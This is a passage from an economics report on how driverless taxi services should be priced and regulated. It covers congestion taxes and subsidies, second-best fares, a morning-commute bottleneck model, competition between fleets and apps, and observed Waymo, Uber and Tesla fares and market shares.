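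People who drive themselves limit this strategy because they take whichever route is quicker. If they are at least half of all travellers, they fill the fast route until both routes are equally slow, and the company's control over routes has no effect. If the company carries more than half, one route stays faster, and welfare is lower than with human drivers as long as everyone still travels. When the company's share is only a little above half, the gap in speed between the routes is smaller than it should be. The harm then comes from independent drivers who hardly mind delay but take up space on the fast route.

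The result can change when high fares stop some people from travelling. A company that can sell both a cheap, slow ride and an expensive, fast one prices fewer people out. In the simulations, this benefit outweighed the harm from sorting when people minded delay relatively little.

The taxes that correct these problems differ between independent drivers and the fleet. Independent drivers should pay more on the fast route, to keep it clear for people in a hurry. A company that carries everyone should pay more on the slow route, because the tax per rider rises with the number of people there, which discourages the company from crowding it. But the tax also makes each ride more expensive to provide, and a monopolist may already be serving too few people. The scheme adds a subsidy to raise the number of riders to the best level. This subsidy corrects for market power, whereas Arnott's pays for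 idle cars.

The tax is fairly easy to set, since the regulator needs to know only how many people use each route and how much they generally mind delay. To set the subsidy, the regulator also needs to know how much people value their trips, which is much harder to find out.

No company is close to carrying half the traffic in a large city, so the model describes a possible future. It leaves out empty driving and the cost of running cars, and it assumes a single fleet. Boffa and colleagues expect similar results if several companies share the same roads and compete on the number of cars they send out, but they did not work through that case.

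In the model, the company may receive more in subsidy than it pays in tax. Boffa and colleagues suggest recovering the difference through a fixed licence fee, paid in advance. The fee doesn't depend on the number of rides or the choice of routes, so it would not undo the incentives that the tax and subsidy create.

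## Second-best fares: when subsidies or road tolls are missing

A city that neither subsidises taxis nor charges motorists for the delay they cause can adjust only the fare. Economists call the best fare under these limits second-best. Without a subsidy, riders have to pay for the idle cars, so the fare must be higher than the first-best $3.37. Without a road toll, the city has to account for traffic when it sets the fare, and the best fare may be above or below the marginal cost of a trip, depending on how riders would otherwise travel and how much road space a driverless car takes up.

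### Fares without a subsidy

The driverless example city serves 2,000 trips an hour with 109 idle cars, which cost 65 cents per trip. If riders have to cover that cost, the fare becomes

break-even fare = *c* × (ride time + *w*) + *c* × idle cars / trips = $3.37 + $0.65 = $4.02

This assumes that trips stay at 2,000 an hour. But the higher fare would deter some riders, and the rest would have to share the cost of the idle cars. With the earlier elasticity of −1.5, the fare would settle at $4.12 and trips at about 1,530 an hour.

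A planner, a break-even operator and a monopolist would charge very different fares, but for any given number of trips they would all keep the same number of idle cars. Riders decide whether to travel by looking at the full price. To sell 2,000 trips an hour, a company has to offer a full price of $4.31, and it can do so with a low fare and a long wait or a higher fare and a short wait. Its profit is therefore

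profit = trips × full price − total cost

where total cost includes riders' waiting time as well as the fleet. Once the company has chosen the number of trips, the first term is fixed, and it earns the most by making total cost as low as possible. A planner does the same, and so does a break-even operator that wants to offer riders the lowest full price. At 2,000 trips an hour, all three would keep 109 idle cars.

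They differ in how many trips they serve:

| | Trips an hour | Idle cars | Pickup time | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a subsidy | 2,000 | 109 | 1.9 min | $3.37 |
| Break-even operator | 1,530 | 91 | 2.0 min | $4.12 |
| Monopolist | 260 | 28 | 3.7 min | $14.89 |

The monopolist's row assumes the elasticity stays at −1.5 even when the fare is more than four times the first-best level. Riders would probably become more sensitive to price well before the fare got that high, so a real monopolist would charge less and serve more trips. Still, the table suggests a missing subsidy does far less harm than an unregulated monopoly.

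The break-even row holds only if the operator tries to keep costs down. If a regulator lets the operator recover whatever it spends, the operator has no financial reason to choose the right number of cars.

### When riders value time differently

The result about idle cars does not hold when some riders mind waiting more than others. In the earlier example, with the $15-an-hour riders close to leaving, a monopolist kept 81 idle cars instead of 109. Rosaia (2020) models New York's two largest ride-hailing platforms in *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* and traces this effect to companies' general tendency to choose quality to suit the customers closest to leaving. The economist Michael Spence described this tendency in 1975.

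The break-even operator's choice depends on its aim. *Regulating TNCs* (Li, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2019) includes a version of its model in which the platform provides as many rides as it can while keeping revenue above a minimum. An operator with that aim would also keep 81 idle cars, because only the riders close to leaving affect the number of rides.

A welfare-maximising operator that needed only to break even would keep about 104. It would give a little extra weight to riders close to leaving because it needs their money, but the fare has to rise only slightly above marginal cost. A non-profit taxi service should therefore not use ridership as its only measure of success.

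### Fares without a road toll

Suppose now that the city can pay a subsidy but cannot charge motorists for using the road. A higher taxi fare removes some taxi trips, but it also puts some riders back in their own cars. The best fare is

marginal cost + congestion cost of a taxi trip − *s* × congestion cost of a private trip

where *s* is the share of departing riders who would drive themselves. In the example city, a taxi trip involves 5.6 kilometres of driving and a private trip 5. At a congestion cost of 50 cents per kilometre, the best fare is $6.18 if none of the departing riders would drive, $4.93 if half would and $3.68 if all would.

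The fare that lets the company break even can also be the fare needed to discourage traffic. If half the riders who leave the service would drive instead, the two fares are equal at a congestion cost of about 21 cents per kilometre. Above that level, the company makes a profit at the best fare, so the city loses nothing by refusing to subsidise it.

The best fare is lower if driverless cars take up less road space. *Aggregate Modeling and Equilibrium Analysis of the Crowdsourcing Market for Autonomous Vehicles* assumes that they follow each other closely enough for each to take up 70% of the road space of an ordinary car. A taxi trip then causes less congestion than the private trip it replaces, even counting the drive to the pickup. If all riders who leave the taxi service would drive instead, the best fare falls to $2.84, below marginal cost.

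The same paper compares three fares in an invented city of two million people, where a platform rents driverless cars from their owners. It calls one fare first-best, but because motorists pay no toll, that fare is second-best as this report uses the term.

| | Peak fare | Off-peak fare | Platform's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | $36.70 | $29.20 | $18.5 million |
| Best fare with a profit target of $12 million | $30.90 | $19.30 | $12.0 million |
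| Best fare with no profit target | $29.50 | $16.60 | $7.0 million |

The platform makes a profit even at the fare that is best for society, most likely because of congestion, since similar models without it predict a loss. Guaranteeing the platform $12 million a day also reduces welfare only slightly, since replacing monopoly fares with those in the middle row brings about 95% of the welfare gain that the fares in the bottom row would bring. These fares are far above what driverless taxis charge today, so the amounts mean little. But as in the example city, monopoly pricing causes most of the harm, and requiring the company to cover its costs does much less harm.

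### A model of the morning commute

Satsukawa and Takayama study missing subsidies and missing road tolls together. In their model, a fixed number of commuters travel along one road from a residential area to a city centre. The road ends in a bottleneck that only a limited number of cars can pass each minute. Everyone wants to arrive at the same time, so a queue forms. Commuters choose when to leave, and some arrive early or late to avoid the worst of the queue.

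Commuters also choose between their own car and a driverless taxi. A driver pays for parking and bears the full cost of time spent in traffic. A taxi rider pays a fare and bears a fixed waiting cost, but can work or rest on the way, so an hour in traffic costs a fraction *θ* as much. Driverless cars may travel closer together, so each uses a fraction *κ* of the bottleneck capacity that an ordinary car uses. The taxi company has a fixed cost and a marginal cost per commuter.

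Taxi riders mind queueing less than people in their own cars, so they arrive closest to the ideal time, when the queue is longest, while the others arrive earlier or later. The benefit of switching to a taxi depends on the longest queue that people in their own cars face. As more commuters switch, that queue gets shorter and the benefit shrinks.

In a hypothetical example, there are 10,000 commuters and *θ* is one half. If everyone drives, the longest queue costs a driver $20 worth of time, so the first person to switch saves $10. Apart from queueing time, taking the taxi costs $2 more than driving when the fare equals marginal cost. The first rider would therefore pay up to $8 above marginal cost. That amount falls by $1 for every 1,000 commuters who switch. The company's fixed cost is $12,000 a morning.

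Satsukawa and Takayama compare marginal-cost pricing, average-cost pricing (which also divides the fixed cost among riders), and the fare that maximizes an unregulated monopolist's profit.

| Fare rule | Riders | Fare above marginal cost | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 8,000 | $0 | −$12,000 |
| Average cost | 6,000 or none | $2 | $0 |
| Monopoly | 4,000 | $4 | $4,000 |

### Why regulating too early can fail

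Average-cost pricing has two stable outcomes because the fare depends on the number of riders. With 1,500 riders, each has to contribute $8 to the fixed cost, but they are willing to pay only $6.50 above marginal cost. Some leave, the fare rises for those who remain, and eventually nobody uses the service. With 3,000 riders, each has to contribute $4 and people are willing to pay $5, so others join and the fare falls until there are 6,000 riders. The service needs more than 2,000 riders to grow in this way rather than collapse.

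A regulator who imposes average-cost pricing while the service has fewer than 2,000 riders would therefore destroy it. Satsukawa and Takayama suggest letting the company charge the monopoly fare at first. Ridership then grows to 4,000, above the tipping point. If the regulator introduces average-cost pricing at that stage, the contribution falls from $4 to $3 at once and then to $2 as ridership rises to 6,000. Monopoly ridership is always above the tipping point if the service can more than cover its costs, which in the example requires a fixed cost below $16,000.

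The argument for delay holds if the regulator keeps recalculating the fare from current ridership. Pony AI's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were more than twice its revenue, so even if all of that revenue came from fares, this rule would require fares to more than double. But the regulator could instead set the fare at $2 above marginal cost from the start, based on the 6,000 riders it expects. Ridership would then climb from zero to that level. The company would lose money in the meantime, as new driverless services already do, and it would need to trust the regulator to let it recover those losses later.

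### How a wider road can make commuting worse

Building more road can leave every commuter worse off under average-cost pricing. This is a version of the Downs–Thomson paradox, which Anthony Downs and J. M. Thomson described for public transport. A wider road draws passengers away from trains, and with fewer passengers to pay for them, train service gets worse or fares rise. People who stay on the train lose out, and those who switch to the road may too.

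In the driverless version, the wider road first shortens the queue. People in their own cars gain more from this than taxi riders do, because they mind queueing more, so some riders go back to driving. The company then divides its fixed cost among fewer riders, which raises the fare and drives more of them away. Driverless cars travel closer together than ordinary ones, so each person who switches uses more of the bottleneck's capacity. Total queueing costs can then exceed their level before the road was widened.

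The effect is strongest when the service can barely cover its costs. Suppose the fixed cost in the example is $15,000 and a driverless car uses 40% as much road capacity as an ordinary car. At first, 5,000 riders pay $3 above marginal cost, and congestion costs a person in their own car $14.00.

| Increase in road capacity | Taxi riders | Fare above marginal cost | Congestion cost per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
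| None | 5,000 | $3.00 | $14.00 |
| 4% | 4,250 | $3.53 | $14.33 |
| 5% | 0 | No service | $19.05 |

If nobody changed how they travelled, a 4% wider road would cut the congestion cost to $13.46. With a 5% wider road, no fare attracts enough riders to cover the service's fixed cost, so it closes and everyone drives.

With marginal-cost or monopoly pricing, a wider road always lowers commuting costs, because the fare doesn't rise when riders leave. Under average-cost pricing, the paradox occurs only if driverless cars save a lot of road space, the service is close to failure, or there is some combination of the two. With the original fixed cost of $12,000, a driverless car would have to use less than 17% of the road capacity that an ordinary car uses. Satsukawa and Takayama illustrate the paradox with a value of 1%, so a hundred driverless cars would use as much of the bottleneck's capacity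 as one ordinary car.

Real companies also spread much of their fixed cost over many cities. Losing a few hundred riders on one road would hardly affect Waymo's ability to recover its software costs, though it could matter for a local depot. The paradox justifies checking how a road project would affect a fragile taxi service, but it gives little reason to expect most road projects to backfire.

### When a higher fare is better

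Marginal-cost pricing gives commuters the lowest costs of the three rules, but without a road toll it can be the worst for society once the company's losses are included. This is clearest when driverless cars save no road space. When another commuter switches to a taxi at the busiest time, the queue gets longer for the other riders. The company has to cut the fare to attract that commuter, and the cut only compensates existing riders for the longer queue. Commuters as a group gain nothing, and the company loses revenue.

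In the example, lowering the fare from the monopoly level to marginal cost doubles ridership from 4,000 to 8,000 without making any commuter better off. The company goes from a profit of $4,000 to a loss of $12,000. The monopoly fare is then best for society, because the queue cancels out every benefit except profit.

If driverless cars do save road space, each switch also shortens the rush hour for everyone. Whether a low fare is worthwhile depends on the ratio of two savings:

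*η* = (1 − *κ*) / (1 − *θ*) = saving in road space / saving in the cost of time

The table shows the total saving each morning compared with having no driverless taxis, including the company's profit or loss. The last column gives the best fare when there is no toll.

| Road capacity used by a driverless car | *η* | Marginal-cost fare | Average-cost fare | Monopoly fare | Best fare, relative to marginal cost |
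|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | $68,000 | $60,000 | $44,000 | $1.00 below |
| 85% | 0.3 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $16,000 | $2.50 above |
| 100% | 0 | −$12,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $4.00 above |

When *η* is at least 1, marginal-cost pricing is always the best of the three rules, and a fare below marginal cost would be better still. When *η* is below 1, a higher fare can be better, but only if there are enough commuters. With few commuters, the queue is short and hardly anyone takes a taxi even at marginal cost, so there is no excess taxi use to discourage.

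When *η* is between one half and 1, average-cost pricing beats marginal-cost pricing once the number of commuters passes a threshold. When *η* is below one half and the fixed cost is high enough, average-cost pricing may be better for any number of commuters at which the service is viable. The monopoly fare is the best of the three only when *η* is below one half and the number of commuters is large.

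Satsukawa and Takayama conclude that a regulator concerned with total welfare should leave the monopoly alone until *η* reaches 1 and then introduce average-cost pricing. That rule is safe but more cautious than necessary. In the 85% row, *η* is only 0.3, yet average-cost pricing already beats monopoly by $2,000 a morning. Waiting would also leave commuters paying more for years while the company kept the profit. In these totals, a dollar of profit counts the same as a dollar saved by a commuter, which few city councils would accept unless they could tax or share the profit.

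A toll would do much more good than any of these fares. In the example, a toll that varied through the morning and removed the queue would save $100,000 even without driverless taxis. People in their own cars would be no better or worse off overall, because they would still face inconvenient arrival times but would pay tolls instead of losing time in the queue. The city would collect the money. With the toll in place, the taxi fare should equal marginal cost.

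When *η* is below 1, however, commuters pay more with the toll and the marginal-cost fare than with that fare alone, until the city returns the toll revenue to them. The city could instead spend the revenue on the road. If the cost of building capacity is proportional to the amount built, the best toll raises exactly enough to pay for the best amount of capacity.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The two results about fares depend most on driverless cars travelling closer together. *Aggregate Modeling* assumes that they save 30% of road space and that an hour of travel costs $20 in one, compared with $40 at the wheel. These figures imply an *η* of 0.6, so the best fare could be above marginal cost. The saving in space is more doubtful than the saving in the cost of time, since driverless cars may at first leave larger gaps than human drivers do, while passengers in ordinary taxis can already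 read or work.

Empty driving makes it harder for driverless taxis to save road space. If a driverless car keeps the same distance from the car ahead as other cars do but drives 12% farther because of pickups, as in the example city, *κ* could be as high as 1.12. Satsukawa and Takayama consider only values below 1, though they acknowledge that empty driving could push it higher. Under their formulas, a value of 1.12 would make all three fares worse for society than having no driverless taxis, with a loss of $5,600 a morning under monopoly and $31,200 under marginal-cost pricing. The monopoly would still make its $4,000 profit, so its profit would not show that the service benefits society.

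That calculation is probably too pessimistic for a commuter road. After dropping someone off in the centre, a taxi returning to the suburbs drives against the main flow and may not add to the queue. Empty trips within the centre are more harmful.

A constant waiting time is a reasonable simplification if the company adds cars as ridership grows. It is least safe under marginal-cost pricing, which attracts the most riders, because a low fare with too few cars can cause the long pickups that Castillo and colleagues found in Manhattan. Letting the wait vary would also give growth or decline in ridership a second way to reinforce itself, because more riders would mean shorter waits. This effect is fairly weak. In the example city, the full price at which a driverless service breaks even rises from about $5 at 2,000 trips an hour to about $7.20 at 200, while each rider's share of a fixed cost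 would rise tenfold. The risk of regulating too early therefore comes mainly from fixed costs, not waiting times.

The assumption of a fixed number of commuters favours driverless taxis, because every taxi trip replaces a car trip on the same road. The model has no buses or trains, so it leaves out riders who would add traffic by switching from them to taxis. It also rules out new trips and longer commutes. Li, Liu and colleagues let city size respond to driverless cars and find that the total cost of congestion may rise. With this extra traffic, the best fare without a toll would be higher than in the model.

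The model's single road makes the paradox easier to produce. Everyone who leaves the taxi service has to drive through the same bottleneck at about the same time, whereas in a real city some would take another route or start work later. Both results about fares also assume that commuters differ only in how they travel. If people differ in how much they mind delay, those who most value a quiet hour in the car would switch first, and the benefit to later riders would fall faster than in the model.

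## Who owns the driverless cars, and how much competition there is

Removing the driver cuts the cost of a trip in the example city by more than half, but riders benefit only if companies have a reason to lower fares. An unregulated monopolist with driverless cars would charge $14.89, more than the $9.75 that a human-driven service would charge to break even at 2,000 trips an hour. How much of the saving reaches riders depends on who owns the cars, who runs the app and how many companies compete.

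### Cars, apps and owners

An integrated company owns both the cars and the app. Waymo works this way in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where it keeps the whole fare. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*, an investor research report, estimates that companies like Waymo have about 60% of the fare left after the direct costs of a ride. But they have to finance cars that cost $50,000 to $175,000 each.

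A platform can instead buy driverless cars or hire them from others, such as private owners or finance companies like Moove. When it hires them, the contract determines who bears the cost of idle time. If the platform pays a fixed rent, it bears that cost, as an integrated company does. If it pays per ride, the owner bears the cost, as human drivers do now.

On a shared app, several fleets serve the same riders, and one dispatcher sends the nearest suitable car regardless of who owns it. Uber wants to run such an app for both driverless taxis and human drivers, and its chief executive said it was on track to offer driverless taxis in up to 15 cities by the end of 2026, according to TTNews. The car owners may compete hard, but if most riders use one app, that app has little competition to keep its commission down.

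### Is this a natural monopoly?

The case for a natural monopoly rests on economies of density. When a driverless service in the example city breaks even, its full price is

full price = $3 + $24.71 / ∛(trips per hour)

Of the full price, $3 pays for the 15-minute ride. The rest covers idle cars, the drive to the pickup and the rider's waiting time, and it shrinks as trips increase. The table shows the full price if companies split the trips equally and each rider uses only one app.

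| Trips an hour in the city | One company | Two companies | Four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $4.96 | $5.47 | $6.11 |
| 20,000 | $3.91 | $4.15 | $4.45 |

At 2,000 trips an hour, dividing the city between two companies costs riders an extra 51 cents a trip. A larger company could also undercut a smaller one.

The advantage shrinks as the market grows. In the *Online appendix for “Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride-Hailing”*, Lian and van Ryzin prove that the highest share of time a fleet can spend carrying riders rises with demand, but more and more slowly. By their formula, doubling trips from 1,000 to 2,000 an hour in the example city would raise that share from 74% to 78%, while doubling them from 10,000 to 20,000 would raise it only from 86% to 88%.

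Even in a small market, the loss of density matters much less than the monopoly fare. Suppose each company chooses how many trips to serve, taking its rivals' numbers as given, and riders choose the service with the lowest full price. With the usual elasticity of −1.5, the results are as follows.

| Companies | Total trips an hour | Pickup time | Fare | Hourly profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
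| One | 260 | 3.7 min | $14.89 | $2,580 |
| Two | 820 | 3.2 min | $6.24 | $610 |
| Three | 980 | 3.4 min | $5.22 | $110 |

When a second company enters a monopolist's market, the fare falls by more than half. Pickups also get quicker, because the lower fare attracts so many riders that each company is larger than the monopolist was. With a fourth company, all four would lose money. Even three may be too many for a city of this size, because the profit calculations leave out engineering and mapping costs. Density therefore limits the number of companies, but it doesn't follow that a city is better off with one.

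Uber and Lyft have both been large companies in the United States for years using human drivers. Together they had 98% of the ride-hailing market in 2018, according to figures cited in Siddiq and Taylor's working paper *Ride-hailing Platforms*. Lyft survived as the smaller of the two partly because a driver can wait for requests on both apps at once, so the same idle car shortens pickups for both companies. A driverless car that appears only on its owner's app can't do this, so a small driverless company would find it harder to survive than Lyft did.

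Riders can make up for some of this by checking several apps. If everyone in the example city checked both companies' apps and took the nearest car, two fleets with 55 idle cars each would give almost the same pickup times as one fleet with 109. Some riders use more than one app. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed 268 Uber customers who had started using Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, they averaged about 16 rides with Uber and 9 with Waymo or Lyft. These customers were unusually heavy users, and someone who takes a taxi once a month has less reason to install a second app.

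Earlier research on platforms with human drivers gives some support for having fewer companies. Siddiq and Taylor cite Nikzad, who found that competition helps drivers but may hurt riders, and Lin and colleagues, who found that a merger can benefit both drivers and riders. Mergers look less attractive for driverless fleets because there are no drivers to share in the gains and, at least in the example city, the harm from a monopoly's higher fare is much greater than the benefit of density.

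### How cheaper cars can raise fares

Lian and van Ryzin compare four kinds of market. Human drivers and driverless cars either share one dispatch app or use separate apps, and the driverless cars belong either to a monopolist or to many competing owners. Drivers join or leave until they earn just enough to make the work worthwhile.

With separate apps, the fare has to satisfy this condition as long as some human drivers remain:

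fare per hour of riding × share of drivers' time spent carrying riders = pay needed to attract drivers

When driverless cars take riders from human-driven cars, the human-driven cars are spread more thinly, so they spend less of their time carrying passengers. If drivers still need the same hourly pay, their fares have to rise.

Suppose human drivers cost $30 an hour and serve all 2,000 trips in the example city, at a break-even fare of $9.75. A driverless company with its own app then takes half the trips. Pickups by the remaining human drivers now take 2.8 minutes instead of 2.3, and their service's break-even fare rises to $10.34. The driverless company's pickups are slightly quicker, so it can charge up to $10.58 before its riders would prefer a human driver, while each trip costs it $4.29. Riders of both services pay more than before, even though half the cars have become 60% cheaper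 to run.

This example, which holds the total number of trips fixed, shows why human drivers are an unreliable check on a driverless monopoly. They would at first keep its fare well below $14.89, but this limit would rise as their service shrank. At 200 trips an hour, human drivers would have to charge $12.35 to break even.

Fares can fall even with separate apps. As the human-driven service shrinks, the drivers who demand the highest pay are usually the first to leave, so the service can pay the rest less. Fares fall if this saving outweighs the loss of density. Lian and van Ryzin prove that without economies of density, driverless cars lower fares in all four kinds of market.

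When human drivers and driverless cars share an app, the dispatcher can send the nearest car of either kind, so human drivers lose no density. Fares then always fall if pay per driver drops as the number of drivers drops, and they fall further when driverless owners compete. Competing owners keep adding cars as long as each added car earns more than it costs, while a monopolist stops earlier to keep fares high.

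The case for a shared app is weaker in practice, because the equilibrium condition gives drivers all the fare revenue, with no commission for the app, while real platforms keep a good deal of it. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* puts the average platform fee in the second quarter of 2026 at $5.30 a trip for Uber and $3.11 for Lyft, up 14% and 26% in a year. These fees also cover insurance, so they are not all profit. Still, a shared app without a serious rival could raise its commission as cars became cheaper and keep much of the saving, so riders need competition between apps as well as between fleets.

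### Platforms that compete for drivers

In *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, Siddiq and Taylor (2022) study platforms that compete for both riders and drivers. In the working paper, one platform first decides how many driverless cars to acquire, and then both platforms set fares and drivers' pay. The first platform hires drivers for the trips its driverless cars don't cover, while its rival relies entirely on drivers. Demand and the supply of drivers change in proportion to fares and pay, and the model leaves out waiting times.

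A ride-hailing platform with driverless cars needs fewer drivers and offers them less pay, so a rival without driverless cars can hire drivers more cheaply. But the platform also cuts its fares, which takes riders from the rival. Siddiq and Taylor show that the rival gains if drivers respond more strongly to the other platform's pay, relative to their own platform's pay, than riders respond to the other platform's fares, relative to their own platform's fares.

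For example, suppose two platforms each provide 1,200 rides an hour and keep $6 a ride after paying drivers. At each platform, raising the fare by $1 cuts demand by 400 rides an hour, and raising pay by $1 a ride attracts enough drivers for 400 more. One platform then gets enough driverless cars for 200 rides an hour. If each platform's supply of drivers responds half as much to its rival's pay as to its own, and its demand responds a fifth as much to its rival's fare as to its own, fares fall by 28 cents at the platform with driverless cars and 8 cents at the other, whose profit rises by about $115 an hour. If the two proportions are swapped, fares fall by 30 and 13 cents, and the second platform's profit falls by about $115 an hour.

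Riders pay less in both cases, whereas fares in the example city could rise because each service depended on its own density, a factor this model leaves out. The model's results therefore apply best to busy places where one more idle car hardly shortens the wait.

Siddiq and Taylor also find that greater competition for drivers affects fares differently depending on whether a platform has driverless cars. Without them, drivers become more expensive and fares rise. With them, the platform's fare can fall, presumably because it buys more cars to avoid the expensive drivers and then needs more riders to fill them.

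When competition for drivers gets tougher, the driverless fleet grows if the platforms don't compete for riders, but it can shrink if they do. A likely reason is that a platform with a larger driverless fleet leaves more drivers for its rival, which uses the cheaper labour to cut its fares. The effects on both fares and fleet size depend on particular conditions, so a city could not assume that more competition for drivers would bring either lower fares or more driverless cars.

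### Can a platform of human drivers win?

Noh, Tunca and Xu, in *Evolution of Ride Services*, compare a platform of human drivers with a driverless company that owns its cars. They find that the platform often does better unless the driverless company's costs are much lower. According to *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (Maryland Smith Research, 2026), the university's account of the work, one reason is that a platform can quickly change the number of drivers by adjusting its commission, while a driverless company has to buy cars. Another is that a platform loses less in a price war because it has no cars to pay for. Tunca points to Cruise, the driverless-taxi business that General Motors closed after spending heavily on research and cars.

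Owning its cars also helps a driverless company in a price war. In the example city, running a car it already owns costs about 85 cents a trip, so the company would rather accept a $4 fare than leave the car parked, even if such fares never recovered what it paid for the car. A trip with a human driver costs at least about $8.60. A driverless company with a rich parent company can therefore keep fares below drivers' costs for a long time.

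Noh and colleagues also warn that a driverless company with high costs can reduce welfare when riders are impatient, even though it adds competition. Both competitors cut fares, so more people ask for rides, and waits get longer if the number of cars doesn't keep up with demand. In the duopoly example above, lower fares brought more riders and shorter pickups because both companies could add cars freely. The warning is most relevant to the first years of a driverless service, when cars are scarce and expensive.

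### What riders have paid

Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, has collected the most useful public data on driverless fares. For its first sample, it recorded nearly 90,000 offers for the same routes at the same times in San Francisco from March 25 to April 25, 2025. Waymo's average fare was $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, according to CleanTechnica (2025).

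Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives the average fares from a second sample, which included Tesla. Particle News' *Tesla undercuts on robotaxi price as Waymo closes gap*, an aggregator's summary, gives the average waits. According to the summary, Obi simulated 94,348 requests in the San Francisco Bay Area from November 27, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The table's last column adds the value of the wait at $30 an hour.

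| | Average fare | Average wait | Full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, with a driver | $8.17 | 15.3 min | $15.83 |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 5.1 min | $18.04 |
| Uber | $17.47 | 3.2 min | $19.05 |
| Waymo | $19.69 | 5.7 min | $22.56 |

Waymo's premium over Uber fell from 31% to 13% between the two samples. Nearly three quarters of the reduction in dollars came from Uber's higher fare, and the rest from Waymo's lower one. The second sample ran from Thanksgiving to New Year's Day, when demand is unusual, and may have covered different routes. The quoted fares presumably exclude tips, so a rider who tips an Uber driver 13% pays about the same as on Waymo.

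Tesla's low fare doesn't show how much removing a driver saves, because its Bay Area cars still had one. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* describes a small fleet with employees at the wheel, operating under a charter permit. Tesla was probably subsidising the rides, according to Axios. The long wait also offset much of the discount. A rider who valued waiting time at more than about $43 an hour would have been better off with Lyft.

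Later figures cover human-driven rides only. Gridwise puts the median fare in the second quarter of 2026 at $18.01 for Uber and $14.99 for Lyft, up 10% and 7% from a year earlier. It attributes the increase partly to a growing share of premium rides. Driverless taxis are too few to have raised fares nationwide, so Uber's higher fares in San Francisco may have had little to do with Waymo.

Zoox offered free rides when it started, as Molla notes in *Tesla’s Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo*. By August 2026, a ride could cost more than an Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026). Neither price necessarily had much to do with what a trip cost Zoox, since its parent, Amazon, can cover the losses.

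Waymo's fares are a better guide to what riders will pay than to what a ride costs Waymo to provide. A company with few cars and many willing riders sets the highest fare that still fills its cars, so it would charge about the same whether a trip cost it $4 or $12. Waymo's premium shows that many people will pay more for a driverless ride, at least among those who chose Waymo in San Francisco, but it isn't evidence that driverless taxis will stay expensive.

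The fares also don't seem to be below the direct cost of a ride. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimates Waymo's revenue at $355 million a year as of February 2026. At 400,000 rides a week, that is about $17 a ride, in line with Obi's figures. If 60% is left after direct costs, a ride costs Waymo about $7, leaving $10 towards research, expansion and other shared costs. Alphabet and outside investors pay the rest of those shared costs. This is an unaudited estimate for investors, but it suggests that Waymo could cut fares considerably and still cover the direct cost of each ride.

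In November 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars and gave more than 500,000 rides a week, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). That is about 18 rides per car per day, slightly fewer than in February. If Waymo reaches its target of 20,000 cars, it will probably have to lower fares to keep them busy, and those lower fares would be better evidence of its costs than today's fares are.

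### Market shares

The research firm YipitData estimates that Waymo had 15% of ride-hailing bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles in June 2026, and 16% in Phoenix. Its share had recently reached 16%, 17% and 19% in the three cities, according to a report on a Russian technology site, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Its share of rides was probably lower. If Waymo charged an average of 20% more than its competitors, 15% of bookings by value would be about 13% of rides.

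*Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (The Star, 2025) reported an earlier YipitData estimate that gave Waymo 27% of San Francisco's market. The drop from that figure doesn't mean that Waymo lost nearly half its share in a year, because the area used to calculate the share has changed. BOND, an investment firm that published the earlier estimates, notes that they covered only bookings within the San Francisco operating zone, and Waymo has since expanded its service area. A company that moves into suburbs where it is still little known can lose measured market share even while its rides increase everywhere.

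Market share also doesn't show where Waymo's riders came from. *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025*, Earnest Analytics' study of card data, found that Uber customers spent 7.5% less on Uber four quarters after their first Waymo ride. But Waymo may not have caused that drop, because a later YipitData comparison found that Uber trips fell by 13.8% among people who started using Waymo and by 13.2% among Uber customers in the same cities who never did. The new Waymo users took 11% more rides in total, so Waymo may have mostly added rides. However, these people chose to try Waymo, perhaps because they were about to travel more, and the sample included only 268 of them.

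### Waymo and Uber part ways

The clearest American example of a mixed fleet on a shared app has been in Austin and Atlanta, where riders who request an ordinary Uber may get a Waymo car or a human driver. Under the agreement described in Bloomberg's *Uber, Waymo Expand Driverless Rides to Austin, Atlanta* (2024), Uber dispatches, cleans and repairs the cars, while Waymo operates the driving system and provides roadside assistance. Waymo offered rides in the two cities only through Uber, and Uber could not add other driverless fleets there.

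Waymo has told Uber that it will launch its own app in both cities in January 2028. Uber says the existing cars will stay on its app until at least May 2028, when the contract ends, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix* (Popa, 2026) reports that the companies had already ended a three-year pilot in Phoenix. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, complained that customers using Uber could not be sure of getting a Waymo, and said Waymo wanted a direct relationship with its riders.

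A shared app treats different cars as substitutes, so it gives riders the nearest one. A company that charges more for its own cars does not want riders to see them as interchangeable with others. With its own app, it can also set the fare and avoid sharing the revenue. Waymo may therefore gain from leaving a shared app even if riders as a whole wait longer. Leaving is more attractive with a larger fleet, because Waymo will lose less density of cars by operating alone.

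Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* that Uber will be free to bring other driverless fleets to the two cities. Both cities could then have competing apps, with competing fleets on Uber's app. Riders would lose some density but gain a choice, a trade that was well worth making in the example city. In Lian and van Ryzin's model, the result would depend on how much competition Waymo faced from the other driverless fleets. Comparing fares and waits before and after the change would help test this, although both cities will probably also have more cars by 2028, which should lower fares under either arrangement.

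## Human drivers and driverless cars in the same market

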